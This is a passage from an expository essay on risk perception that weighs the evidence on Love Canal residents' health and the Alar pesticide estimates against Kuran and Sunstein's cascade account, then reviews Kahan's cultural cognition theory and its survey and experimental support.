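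The summary they borrowed, which reported no abnormal trends, was too confident because the evidence in 1999 was thin and mixed. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) reviewed the studies of the early 1980s, which had covered blood counts, nerve function, chromosomes, cancer, birth weight, birth defects and children's growth, and called the results "largely equivocal or contradictory". None of those studies had followed anyone beyond 1982. The state did not begin its long-term follow-up until 1996, and the article on deaths did not appear until 2008.

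The EPA study also didn't address the question that worried the residents. Samples taken after people have left an area can help show whether others could safely move in, but they can't show what a family breathed in its basement in 1975. Officials gathered more direct evidence from 1978 on, taking more than 800 air samples from 400 houses. The highest levels of two of the chemicals were in the homes nearest the landfill.

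The state had also stored blood taken from residents in 1978, and researchers later tested it for eight chemicals. Austin and colleagues (2011) report in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* that three of these turned up in most of the people tested, and that two of the three were at higher levels in those who had lived closest to the canal. So the contamination did occur, and some of it probably reached people's bodies, but the blood tests don't show whether it made them ill.

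### What happened to the residents' health

A well-designed study in 1984 found no more chromosome damage among residents than in another neighbourhood in the same county, which largely discredits the leaked 1980 report of such damage. The early evidence on cancer and births is harder to interpret. In 1981 Dwight Janerich and colleagues compared cancer rates across the census tracts of Niagara Falls. In the tract that included Love Canal, the rate of respiratory cancer was 1.7 times the state rate for men and twice the state rate for women. But it was also high in other tracts and in the city as a whole, and the researchers did not know who smoked.

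Two studies of birth weight found no excess of small babies at Love Canal compared with other places, but both found more in the neighbourhood's "wet" homes than in its "dry" ones. The wet homes stood on low ground or on swales, old natural drainage channels that might have carried chemicals away from the dump. Reports of more birth defects relied on volunteers and on parents' own accounts, so the families with most reason to worry may have been more likely to take part.

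The state follow-up was much larger. It began with 6,181 people who had lived in the emergency area at some time since 1940. The health department had interviewed them or their parents between 1978 and 1982. Researchers searched death records for all of them, and *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) checked 5,052 of them against the state cancer registry. The researchers compared the numbers of deaths and cancers up to 1996 with the numbers expected at the rates for people of the same age and sex in New York State outside New York City.

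In the table, a ratio of 1 means that residents fared as expected. The last column gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, chance could account for the difference. The expected numbers were calculated from the published ratios and rounded.

| Outcome up to 1996 | Observed | Expected | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 725 | 697 | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
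| Deaths from heart attack | 126 | 91 | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury or poisoning | 62 | 44 | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 304 | 320 | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 23 | 16 | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 12 | 8 | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

Love Canal residents died and got cancer at ordinary rates. Even the top of the cancer ratio's range would mean only about sixteen more cases than expected among some 5,000 people over eighteen years. Most of these people had lived some way from the canal, so the average could have hidden a danger confined to the nearest houses. To check for this, Gensburg and colleagues compared residents with one another and found that extra years in the homes closest to the landfill made no measurable difference to overall cancer risk.

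The excess of heart attacks disappears when the comparison is with Niagara County, so it may reflect something about the region. Within the group, however, the risk of dying from a heart attack rose by about 6 per cent for each year a person had lived next to the covered landfill, though this association weakened over time. Deaths from injury were high by either comparison. Among women, there were 24 such deaths when about 12 were expected. Women's deaths from road accidents and suicide were both higher than expected, although there were very few suicides. Gensburg and colleagues could not rule out a direct effect of the chemicals on the heart or nervous system, and suggested that stress might also have played a part.

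If stress caused any deaths, Kuran and Sunstein's side could count them as harm done by the alarm. A former resident could reply that the stress came from living beside a leaking dump and then losing a home, and that calmer news coverage wouldn't have prevented either. The data can't separate these causes.

The study of births gives the residents more support. Austin and colleagues identified 1,799 babies born to 980 of the women between 1960 and 1996. Babies born at Love Canal before the relocation were more likely to be premature than babies in the rest of the state, and the difference was statistically significant. Fewer boys than expected were conceived there. Birth defects were more common than expected among boys born between 1983 and 1996, but that could be chance. The prematurity result also calls for caution because the study tested several outcomes. Still, it concerns pregnancy,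 and pregnant women were among the few people the state first asked to leave.

All three studies share some large gaps. The researchers had interviewed about 95 per cent of the people who lived in the area in the 1970s but only about 60 per cent of those from the 1960s, and probably fewer still from the years when the dump lay open. They counted no deaths from before the interviews and no cancers from before 1979. Nobody had measured the chemicals before 1978, so they had to estimate exposure from addresses and dates. The group was also young, with a median age of 49 in 1996, and bladder and kidney cancer mostly occur at older ages. These cancers appeared seventeen times as common among people who had played near the dump as children as among other residents, but that figure was based on only two cases. Richard Clapp, a public health researcher at Boston University, argued from such limits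 in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that the health effects were not yet fully known (Clapp, 2009).

Former residents made similar objections more angrily. At a reunion in 2008, they complained that the state had left many people out of the study, Scott (2008) reported for a Buffalo radio station. The organisation that Lois Gibbs founded after leaving Love Canal called the study a whitewash in *The Final White Wash at Love Canal* (Center for Health, Environment and Justice). The complaint about missing people is correct, but the charge of whitewash fits the published papers badly. The papers reported the raised rates of bladder cancer and premature birth, listed the gaps and recommended further follow-up. Three former residents sat on the committee that advised the researchers.

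The residents were wrong about the likelihood of chromosome damage, and there was no general epidemic of cancer or early death. They were right that chemicals had escaped from the dump. Some harm to pregnancies remains plausible, and a modest rise in bladder or kidney cancer remains possible. The later studies mostly support Kuran and Sunstein on the size of the danger, but not their doubt that there had been any contamination.

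### The line around the canal

Whalen, the state health commissioner, called Love Canal a "great and imminent peril" in the same announcement that asked only pregnant women and children under two to move. Given that wording, Gibbs's question about everyone else was reasonable. A fetus or an infant can suffer harm from a dose that an adult tolerates, so an order that covers only them can make medical sense. But a woman may not know that she is pregnant, and a child's risk doesn't disappear at age two. To justify the rule, the health department needed to explain how much lower the risk was for a three-year-old. Instead, as Kuran and Sunstein themselves recount, it had been giving residents readings without explaining what they meant.

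The state first moved the families whose homes backed onto the landfill or faced it across the street. Families farther out had to wait until 1980. The air and blood samples suggest that if officials had to draw a line, distance was a sensible basis for it. But several hundred people lived within a block of the dump and almost 3,000 within about four blocks, and some of the outer families had homes on the swales. Engineers later dug up the largest swale and found no sign that chemicals had flowed along the bottom, although they found scattered contamination in the soil that builders had used to fill it. The outer families were probably wrong to think that chemicals had travelled along the swales, but in 1978 they had a reason other than rumour to think so.

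The sociologists Martha Fowlkes and Patricia Miller, who interviewed families at the time for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, found them divided over how far the contamination had spread. Those who believed it had spread far tended to be younger and to have children at home, while older residents were more often sceptical. A cascade could still have run through the young families, who saw a good deal of one another. But they also had more to lose if the fears were true, and a parent who is more cautious about a danger to her child than about one to herself hasn't made a mistake about probability.

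The boundary was also unfair, regardless of how much chlorobenzene was in anyone's basement. The state bought houses on one side of a street, while families on the other side were left with houses that few people would want to buy, next to a zone the government had emptied. An offer to buy out anyone who wished to leave would have dealt with this without necessarily implying that the outer streets were poisonous. It would not have been very expensive either. Kuran and Sunstein put the cost of relocating the 700 additional families in 1980 at $3 million or more, with a further $15 million in federal help towards buying new homes. They mainly object to the billions spent on Superfund sites across the country, and fairness to one neighbourhood doesn't justify putting waste dumps at the top of a national list of dangers.

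The residents' distrust of officials predates the press coverage. People complained to the city about smells from the late 1950s onwards, according to Gensburg and colleagues, and there were small fires and explosions before 1976. Before the state began its tests, the consulting firm Calspan found drums at or just below the surface and high levels of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in the storm sewers. It recommended a clay cover and a drainage system, but the city only put window fans in a few contaminated homes, according to the Center for Health, Environment and Justice's *Love Canal Factpack*. The Center is Gibbs's organisation and hardly neutral, but the complaints about smells also appear in the state's own research. Adeline Levine, a sociologist who followed the residents' campaign from 1978, traced much of their anger to their dealings with the authorities.

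Officials also contradicted one another between 1978 and 1982, so a resident who believed them all would have had to change her mind more than once. Early in 1978 the EPA saw no threat in the basements, but that September, a month after declaring an emergency, Whalen published a report with "time bomb" in its title. The following January, *The Love Canal Tragedy* (Beck, 1979), an article in the EPA's magazine, called Love Canal "one of the most appalling environmental tragedies in American history". By 1982 the agency was reporting no evidence of contamination.

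Some of the most frightening language came from the officials in charge of public health, which weakens the picture of calm experts facing a frightened public. Still, not every suspicion was justified. Gibbs and her friends dismissed technical explanations as "a bunch of baloney", and some residents treated any reassuring study as part of a cover-up. People who reason this way can't be persuaded by good evidence.

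### Why the Alar estimates differed so much

With Alar, the argument was over a calculation. The published figures for a child's added risk of cancer were very far apart.

| Source of the estimate | Added risk of cancer |
|---|---|
| NRDC, children who consumed a lot of apple juice and sauce | 1 in 1,100 |
| NRDC, preschool children in general, as the 1999 article reports it | 1 in 4,200 |
| EPA, first review | 1 in 111,000 |
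| EPA, later analysis | 1 in 250,000 |
| California Department of Food and Agriculture | less than 1 in 5,000,000 |

Kuran and Sunstein mistakenly describe the NRDC as predicting that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer "by age six". When the NRDC's report came out, the Los Angeles Times, in *Preschoolers Face 'Intolerable Risk' From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989), reported an estimate of 5,500 to 6,200 children who might get cancer at some time in their lives because of what they ate before age six. The NRDC's own summary of *Intolerable Risk* (1989) also gives the first six years as the period of exposure. The newspaper's figure covers eight pesticides, so it isn't a count of cancers from Alar alone.

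The error makes the NRDC sound much more extreme than it was. Cancer is rare in small children, and thousands of extra cases by the age of six would have been a visible disaster. The same number spread over a lifetime would be almost impossible to notice. If about one person in three gets cancer at some point, an added risk of 1 in 4,200 raises a child's chance from 33.33 to about 33.36 per cent. A parent could reasonably keep buying apples at that risk, while a regulator could just as reasonably consider it far too high, because for 20 million children it means nearly 4,800 cancers. The EPA's two figures would give totals of about 180 and 80.

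For an estimate of this kind, the analyst multiplies the amount of the harmful substance a child swallows per kilogram of body weight by a potency figure. This figure measures how quickly cancer increases with dose, and it comes from animals given far larger amounts. For Alar, the harmful substance was its breakdown product, UDMH. Kuran and Sunstein say the NRDC extrapolated from the interim results of the manufacturer's new tests. But according to *Alar in Fruit* (Zeise, Painter and colleagues, 1991), the NRDC used a potency figure that the EPA had published in 1987, based on a much older experiment on mice.

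That experiment was seriously flawed because Bela Toth, a cancer researcher in Omaha, had given the mice several times the maximum tolerated dose, the most an animal can take without being poisoned, according to ACSH (2009). In a high-dose UDMH study that ACSH also criticises, 80 per cent of the male mice died early, from poisoning rather than cancer, and the EPA acknowledged that such doses made the study questionable. Tumours in poisoned animals are a poor guide to the effects of trace amounts in apple sauce. But UDMH had also caused tumours in other tests. Zeise and colleagues list lung tumours in mice in 1967, further tumours in mice in the early 1970s, and later findings in hamsters and rats. Regulators had discounted the early work partly because it did not follow laboratory rules that came into force only in 1979.

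The rest of the gap came from choices made between the mouse and the child. Zeise and colleagues trace the difference between the NRDC and the EPA to these assumptions:

- whether a dose early in life does more harm than the same dose later
- how much Alar turns into UDMH
- whether to calculate for the average child or for one who drinks a lot of juice
- which value to take from the range of plausible potencies
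- how far to correct for animal tests that ended before all the tumours had time to appear

Even moderate differences in these choices can produce a large disagreement, because their effects multiply. If two analysts differed by a factor of two on each of the five, their final answers would differ by a factor of 32, which is more than the 26-fold gap between the NRDC's 1 in 4,200 and the EPA's 1 in 111,000. According to Zeise and colleagues, cautious but reasonable assumptions could even give a higher risk than the NRDC had claimed. They put the NRDC's average estimate at nearly 1 in 1,000, close to the newspaper's figure for children who consumed a lot of apple products, so the critics did not all attribute the same number to the NRDC.

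Kuran and Sunstein present the estimates as though science had steadily corrected an exaggeration. They cite a United Nations panel that thought even the EPA's last figure was too high and concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. They mention the opposing view only in a footnote, which cites a Washington Post piece by David Rall, a former head of the federal institute for environmental health research, and the paediatrician Philip Landrigan. Rall and Landrigan held that the episode "was based on solid science". Both sides had a case, because the evidence that UDMH causes cancer in animals was fairly good, but estimating how many children would get sick depended on assumptions that nobody could check.

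The NRDC deserves criticism for publicizing its estimate in a way that hid this uncertainty from viewers. The alarm also led people to make mistakes that none of the estimates justified. The caller who wondered whether apple juice belonged in a toxic waste dump was treating juice that posed a very small lifetime risk as if it were poison. Shoppers avoided apple varieties that growers seldom sprayed. The NRDC had not asked for these reactions. Its scientist Lawrie Mott told the Los Angeles Times that the aim was not to scare parents away from fruit, and she advised them to wash it and buy locally grown produce in season.

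### What the EPA had already decided

The EPA's lower estimates still exceeded the usual federal limit for such a risk, 1 in 1,000,000, so they did not mean that the agency considered Alar acceptable. A risk of 1 in 111,000 is nine times that limit, and even 1 in 250,000 is four times. According to ACSH, which thinks the order was a mistake, the agency ordered a phase-out of Alar on 1 February 1989, weeks before the *60 Minutes* broadcast, to be completed in July 1990. The NRDC's *All About Alar* instead describes a proposed ban that the agency failed to carry through. Although the two organisations agree on very little about Alar, both say that the EPA had moved against it before the public alarm.

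By 1986 the baby-food maker Gerber and the juice company Mott's had stopped accepting apples treated with Alar, and by 1989 Maine and Massachusetts had banned it from apples meant for baby food. These companies and states did not need a cascade to act, although the companies may have been worried about their customers as well as the chemical itself. The panic probably sped up, by about a year, a withdrawal that was already coming. That makes the growers' losses look harder to justify, since a slightly slower phase-out would have prevented most of them. It also makes it harder to claim that Alar was harmless and that only public hysteria drove it from the market.

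In its final report in September 1992, the EPA concluded, as quoted by the NRDC, that "the dietary risk posed to the general population in 1989 was unreasonable". In American pesticide law, a risk is "unreasonable" if it outweighs the benefits of using the chemical, so the EPA had weighed risks against benefits, much as Sunstein recommends, and decided against Alar. Kuran and Sunstein, writing seven years later, don't mention the report's conclusion.

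The parents' other complaints depend less on calculation. Growers used Alar to save labour and reduce waste, but the risk fell most heavily on small children, who eat more fruit for their weight than adults do and can't consent to the risk. Shoppers got better-looking fruit, but without labels they couldn't choose unsprayed apples instead. Boycotting apples was crude and hurt growers who had never used Alar, but parents in a supermarket had few better ways to control their children's exposure.

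Parents also had grounds for doubting the EPA, which had proposed a ban after an investigation in 1984 and then dropped it. In February 1989 its acting deputy administrator, John Moore, told the press that food with legal levels of pesticide was "safe for people of all ages". In the same Los Angeles Times report, he said the agency had asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether children were more sensitive to pesticides than adults. Moore thought the existing limits already allowed for children's diets, so he may have been sincere, but he was promising safety when his own agency considered the question open. The Academy reported in 1993 that children were more vulnerable, and in 1996 Congress unanimously passed a law with stricter standards for them.

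The complaint about slow regulation had a basis in the EPA's record, though none of this shows that Alar would have given any particular child cancer.

### Who argued about these cases

Many readers know the dispute from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) by Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped discover the availability heuristic. Kahneman presents Slovic as defending the public's richer idea of risk and Sunstein as defending experts, then retells Love Canal and Alar from Kuran and Sunstein's article. He calls both examples controversial. He notes that claims of damage to health at Love Canal had apparently not been substantiated, and he considers the reaction to Alar excessive. He shares Sunstein's unease about laws that follow from irrational fear, but he agrees with Slovic that policymakers shouldn't ignore a widespread fear even when it is unreasonable.

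The arrangement is fair to their general views, but it can suggest that Slovic defended the residents' and parents' beliefs about their health. His case rests on how people rate hazards and on accidents such as Three Mile Island. Kahan and his colleagues likewise attacked Sunstein's programme as a whole. It was mostly others who contested the facts of the two episodes, including Rall and Landrigan on Alar, and Clapp and Gibbs on Love Canal. Sunstein wrote about both episodes, first with Kuran and again with Richard Zeckhauser in 2011, after the state had published its studies of deaths and cancers. Those studies give him good support on cancer, but they have no bearing on whether a family across the street from the evacuated houses was entitled to the same offer as its neighbours.

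## Cultural cognition: how values shape beliefs about risk

Aaron Wildavsky wrote the book that supplied much of the 1999 article's case against the alarms over Love Canal and Alar. He had also helped create the theory that Kahan later used against Sunstein. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people choose which dangers to worry about according to the kind of society they want. This theory was consistent with his doubts about the alarms, because a cultural explanation of a fear doesn't show whether the fear is justified. If egalitarians are quick to believe that a chemical company is poisoning its neighbours, they may still be right, and the same theory explains why other people are quick to call the company harmless.

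Kahan makes a bolder claim than Slovic's about dread and fairness. The citizen in the dam example accepted the engineers' figure of 1 in 10,000 but gave extra weight to the residents' lack of consent. Kahan thinks that when a danger is politically contested, people with different values often won't even accept the same figure. He calls this cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's cultural worldview.

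### From taboos to questionnaires

Douglas began with religion in *Purity and Danger* (1966), which described premodern societies that expected wrongdoing such as adultery, incest and disrespect for authority to bring disease, natural disasters or infertility. People who think wrongdoing endangers the innocent have an extra reason to punish it. Douglas saw a similar habit in modern life. Shoes seem dirty on a dining table because they don't belong there, even though they aren't dirty in themselves.

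Douglas and Wildavsky applied this idea to pollution and technology. They sorted people's views of society along two dimensions. One runs from hierarchical views, in which rank, sex or family decides who gets what, to egalitarian views, in which such things shouldn't matter. The other runs from individualist views, in which people fend for themselves, to communitarian or solidaristic views, in which people depend on one another and society looks after its members.

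In *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, Kahan and Braman (2006) describe how the theory predicts people will respond to warnings about pollution. Individualists will tend to dismiss the warnings, because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business. Hierarchists will tend to dismiss them too, because a warning of catastrophe implies that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians and communitarians will tend to believe them, because they already see commerce as a source of inequality and selfishness.

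Karl Dake, whose doctoral adviser was Wildavsky, was the first to test this with surveys, in the early 1990s. He used two opinion surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. The questions weren't designed for this purpose, so he picked the ones that seemed to fit and built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. Later researchers often found that answers to questions within a scale correlated poorly. Many people also scored high on scales that were supposed to be opposites, and the theory makes no clear prediction about someone who is both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian.

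Dake's egalitarian scale had another weakness. Its items included statements that "technological growth" hinders human goals and that the misuse of scientific knowledge is a very serious problem. Someone who agrees with those statements will probably also rate technologies as risky, so part of any correlation between the scale and fear of technology comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

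Kahan and his colleagues replaced Dake's scales with two new ones, one for each dimension, so that every person has a single position on each. In the full version, people mark how far they agree with each of thirty statements. Kahan lists them all in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. These are typical:

| Outlook | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
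| Egalitarian | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualist | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Communitarian | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

The new scales are much more consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the answers within a scale go together, has a maximum of 1 and was above 0.70 for both scales in repeated American samples. A shorter version with six statements per scale reached 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism. But a high alpha only shows that the statements measure something in common, not whether it is a culture or, say, ordinary conservatism.

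Douglas herself told Kahan's group that the scales had an American feel, especially in their picture of hierarchy, which draws on the country's history of racial division. Critics of Dake had already found that his scales stopped working well when translated into Swedish or Portuguese, and Kahan suspects that his own would do no better. He thinks researchers should write new questions for each country, because a complaint about "welfare cheats" means something different to a Swede than to an American. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters can always blame the questions if a scale fails to predict fears in a new country.

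Steve Rayner, another cultural theorist, raised a more basic objection by suggesting that worldviews belong to institutions and that people take them up and drop them as they move between workplace, home and club. A chemical engineer who lived beside Love Canal might have thought like a hierarchist at the plant and like a communitarian at a residents' meeting. If Rayner is right, a questionnaire measures only the outlook a person has while filling it in. Kahan doubts Rayner's view but accepts that an experiment could settle the question by moving people at random between settings and seeing whether their fears changed.

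### Three models of risk perception

Kahan, Slovic and their co-authors organised their 2006 review of *Laws of Fear* around three models of how people judge danger. Kahan (2005) gives a short version in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*. The first model comes from economics. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a later study of public reactions to climate technology, traces it to Chauncey Starr, whose method Slovic had set out to replace.

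| Model | How people judge a danger | What emotion does | Who should set policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational weigher | They weigh costs and benefits well, at least on average and over time | Follows from the judgment | Mostly markets |
| Irrational weigher | They try to weigh them but use shortcuts that mislead | Replaces analysis and distorts it | Experts shielded from politics |
| Cultural evaluator | They ask what treating the activity as dangerous would say about their values | Shows them which position fits their values | The public, through procedures that people with different values can accept |

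Kahan and his co-authors put Sunstein in the second row, as an "irrational weigher", and themselves in the third. The label is rather unfair to Kuran and Sunstein's 1999 article. They thought that people could reach a badly mistaken consensus even though each of them had behaved reasonably. Someone who joins an informational cascade has little information, so it is sensible for her to trust so many friends.

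Kahan's strongest argument for the third model rests on patterns of disagreement. Sunstein's theory mainly explains why the public differs from experts. It explains much less about why members of the public differ so sharply from one another, when they all have limited time and use the availability heuristic. Kahan and Braman point out that people's opinions on unrelated dangers are correlated. Someone who thinks gun control doesn't reduce violence is also likely to think that global warming is a minor problem and that abortion endangers women's health. Knowing the facts about guns doesn't help a person judge the risks of climate change, so ignorance alone wouldn't produce this pattern. Experts, who have the most information, also disagree in similar ways.

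A rival explanation is that people adopt these opinions as a package from political parties and news outlets. Kahan and Braman would say that this is partly what they mean, since people choose which outlets to trust based on their values. But a party could also combine positions for its own reasons, such as winning over a particular industry, and loyal voters would accept them even if no underlying vision of society connected them.

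### Why beliefs would follow values

Kahan and Braman summarise their position as "culture is prior to facts". They mean that a person's worldview influences what she believes the consequences will be, not only that she cares more about her values than about consequences. Douglas and Wildavsky had explained this influence by its usefulness to the group, since a shared fear helps sustain a way of life. Many social scientists distrust such explanations because they seem to attribute purposes to the group itself. Kahan and Braman proposed three causes that operate on individuals.

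Values shape beliefs about risk through three mechanisms. The first is discomfort: people dislike believing that something they consider noble does harm, or that something they consider contemptible is safe. A man whose father taught him to hunt will be uncomfortable with evidence that guns in the home kill children. The second is feeling. People judge how harmful an activity is partly by their emotional reaction to it, and their values affect that reaction. The third is trust, which Kahan and Braman consider the most important. Almost nobody can personally check whether polluted groundwater causes leukaemia, so people rely on those they trust, who tend to have similar values and who also rely on one another.

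People who reason correctly can still disagree about a risk if they differ in how much they trust the source of the evidence. Suppose two neighbours both think there is a 50 per cent chance that a dump is dangerous. Five independent studies then report that it is. The first neighbour thinks studies by these scientists give the right answer nine times out of ten. By the rules of probability, she should be 90 per cent sure after one study and more than 99.99 per cent sure after five. The second neighbour believes the scientists would be equally likely to report danger whether or not the dump was safe, so he should still be at 50 per cent after all five. A sixth study wouldn't settle their disagreement, but evidence about the scientists' past accuracy might.

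Kahan and Braman then describe what happens inside each group. If slightly more members hold one view at the start, the group hears more arguments for it. Those who half agree overstate their support to win approval, and doubters keep quiet to avoid blame. The group ends up more certain than any member was at first. Kahan and Braman cite Sunstein's work on group polarisation and Kuran's book on people who hide their real opinions for this account. The process is essentially an availability cascade, but it runs within a group of like-minded people instead of through the whole public. The two theories are less opposed than the titles of the reviews and replies suggest. Kuran and Sunstein describe how a belief spreads from person to person, and Kahan and Braman add a reason it might stop spreading when it reaches people with other values.

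Kahan's writings contain two versions of the claim that values shape beliefs about risk, and they support different conclusions about policy. In the essay with Braman, people sincerely want to be safe and prosperous, and their values affect which evidence they find believable. Kahan and Braman concede that cultural cognition, understood this way, "is also a bias", and that it can keep people from accepting a fact long after scientists have established it. But in his 2005 post, Kahan wrote that egalitarians want stricter gun laws more because they hate what guns stand for than because they expect to be safer. On that version, correcting factual claims would change little.

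One survey result fits the second version. The Yale group asked people who opposed more gun control to suppose that it would greatly reduce crime. About 87 per cent agreed that it would still be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-defence. They could separate a value from a factual belief when asked. That supports Kahan's view that more statistics won't end the argument. But it also weakens the case for giving weight to their factual beliefs, because they object on principle, whatever guns do to the crime rate.

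### Which events come to mind

Sunstein thinks vivid events cause people to exaggerate a risk. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), Kahan asks why the same event leads people to exaggerate different risks. After news of a school shooting, egalitarians and communitarians picture the dead children and become more worried about guns. Hierarchists and individualists notice that the law stopped teachers from bringing guns to school and become more worried about gun control. Both groups use the availability heuristic, but different things come to mind.

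If this is right, availability can't fully explain a public fear, because it doesn't explain why people remember one part of a story and forget another. Love Canal could easily have divided people this way. A company buried the waste, but a public school board then took the land for a dollar, and the city did little about the smells. An egalitarian might remember it as a story about corporate greed, and an individualist as one about government incompetence. Both could still have agreed that the basements were dangerous, so people who remember a story differently don't always disagree about how large the risk is.

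Kahan also uses this argument against the idea of mass panic. He says that most hierarchists and individualists rejected the fear of nuclear power that egalitarians shared, and that other groups never adopted the hierarchists' belief that abortion is medically dangerous. Contagion alone does not explain a fear that affects only people with certain values. But Kuran and Sunstein never claimed that a cascade must reach everyone. Their model requires people to differ in how readily they yield to others, and worldview may be one reason they differ.

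### Emotion as a perception of value

Kahan gives his fullest account of what fear is for in the same article. He draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that emotions are judgments of value. On this view, grief is the right response to the death of a loved one, and anger is the right response to an insult for someone who cares about her honour. A person who never felt either would fail to understand something about her own life. Kahan also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who found that patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion had trouble recognising what mattered to them and acting on it.

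Kahan argues that people recognize which position fits their values through feelings such as dread of nuclear waste or disgust at handguns, and that extra time or data could not replace those feelings. He reinterprets probability neglect in the same way. Someone who keeps worrying about being defenceless, even when the figures show that guns are more likely to hurt him than protect him, may care more about dying with honour than about staying alive. His concern would then have no reason to change with the probability.

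Kahan's explanation is most plausible where an activity has become a symbol of one group, as guns have in the United States. It doesn't easily fit the law students who told Sunstein they would pay almost the same amount to remove a cancer risk whether it was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Treating those two risks alike doesn't clearly express any particular value, and arsenic in drinking water isn't an obvious symbol of anyone's way of life.

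Kahan also moves quickly from the claim that a fear fits a person's values to the conclusion that the person is not biased. A fear can fit someone's values and still come with a false belief about how many people will die. Kahan accepts part of this criticism. He thinks people can criticise an emotion by criticising the values behind it. His example is patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept much greater risks in the same operation. If their fear expresses contempt for gay men, he thinks whether the law should act on it is a question of justice. Identifying the value behind a fear may therefore be a reason to give the fear less weight.

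### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan, Slovic, Braman and two colleagues asked people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, to test whether emotion replaces information or works with it. About 80 per cent of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet close to 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Only some participants received information before giving their opinion.

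Kahan reasoned that if emotion is a shortcut for people who lack information, it should matter less to those who have some. Instead, the researchers found that feelings about nanotechnology predicted judgments of its risk more strongly among people who already knew something about it. Feelings and worldviews also explained more of the differences in opinion among participants who had been given information than among those who had not. Kahan concluded that people need some information before they can tell what a technology means for their values. He said the study was definitely not conclusive.

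The result about feelings has a simpler explanation. When people learn that a technology may be dangerous, they worry more about it and are more likely to rate it as risky, so their feelings and risk ratings will match more closely after they have read about it than before. The rational weigher model, in which emotion follows from judgment, would predict the same result. Kahan rejects that model because other studies suggest that feelings come before beliefs about risk, but this experiment doesn't show which comes first.

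The result about worldviews is harder to attribute to ignorance. People who received the same information moved apart along cultural lines, but they should have moved closer together if ignorance caused their disagreement. They may still have drawn on other knowledge. An egalitarian who remembers several cases of companies hiding the dangers of a new product has reason to read a balanced account of nanotechnology with suspicion, whatever she feels about the technology.

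### What the national survey found

The 2006 review drew on a survey by Kahan, Braman, Slovic and the political scientist John Gastil. They surveyed about 1,800 people, broadly representative of the United States, and measured their worldviews, their beliefs about many policies, and characteristics such as sex, race, income, education and political ideology. Egalitarian and communitarian people were more concerned about global warming, nuclear power and pollution in general than hierarchical and individualist people were. Kahan and Braman report that worldview predicted these beliefs better than anything else they measured.

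Other researchers had found patterns similar to the environmental result for nuclear power, genetically modified crops and oil drilling in the Arctic, often with different scales. Kahan's group also found the pattern for guns and the death penalty. The more telling results are those that a single left-right scale wouldn't predict, because the two dimensions divide people differently. Hierarchists and communitarians saw street drugs as a serious danger to society, while individualists and egalitarians did not. Promiscuous sex alarmed hierarchists but not individualists or egalitarians.

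In their summary, Kahan and Braman rank worldview above sex, race and income as a predictor of fear, but they don't say how much of the variation in fear it explains. The ranking supports the claim that worldview matters more than the usual demographic categories, but not the claim that a person's fears are mostly cultural. If the correlation between a worldview scale and fear of pollution were 0.3, worldview would account for 9 per cent of the variation in that fear (0.3 squared). Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of it unexplained. At either level, the scale could still predict fear better than sex, race or income.

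It is also debatable whether the scales measure something deeper than politics. Many of the statements are political opinions. One is that government regulations are almost always a waste of money, so it is unsurprising that people who agree with it also think regulating business harms the economy. Kahan and Braman answer that party and ideology predicted the opinions only of people who knew a lot about politics, while worldview predicted everyone's. This difference suggests that the scales pick up attitudes people hold without connecting them to a party. But a scale of a dozen or more statements measures an attitude more precisely than a single question about whether someone is liberal or conservative. To show that culture explains more than ideology, researchers would have to measure both equally well.

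The survey also can't show whether values or fears came first. In a comment under the 2005 post, someone who appears to be Kahan says that an egalitarian might easily come to see industry as dangerous, but that fear of nuclear power would hardly persuade anyone to redistribute wealth. The commenter adds that Slovic's colleague Ellen Peters had found that a statistical model running from culture to fear fitted the data better than the reverse. That is some evidence that values come first, but a model fitted to answers people gave at one time can't rule out a common cause such as upbringing or the local newspaper. Love Canal also suggests how fear could change values. A woman who had never thought much about corporations might well become more egalitarian after finding chemicals in her basement and struggling for two years to get help.

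Finally, people may say things in surveys that they don't quite believe. Kahan allows that participants could be "just as likely" to report the view that best expresses their values as to hold it. He thinks voters behave similarly, since a single vote rarely affects a person's life, so the surveys may still predict what people will demand from government. But if some participants were only showing which side they were on, the surveys overstate how far values change beliefs, and some of the apparent cultural cognition was closer to a reputational cascade.

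### Why careful thinkers may disagree more

In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality. Kahan's group spent the next ten years testing that reply. They reasoned that if people rely on their group's opinion because they don't think hard enough, those who think hardest should agree more with experts and with one another.

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan's account of the research, reports that people who scored highest on tests of careful, effortful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. Kahan concluded that people use whatever reasoning skill they have to defend their group's shared beliefs. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a paper from the programme, applies this idea to skill with numbers.

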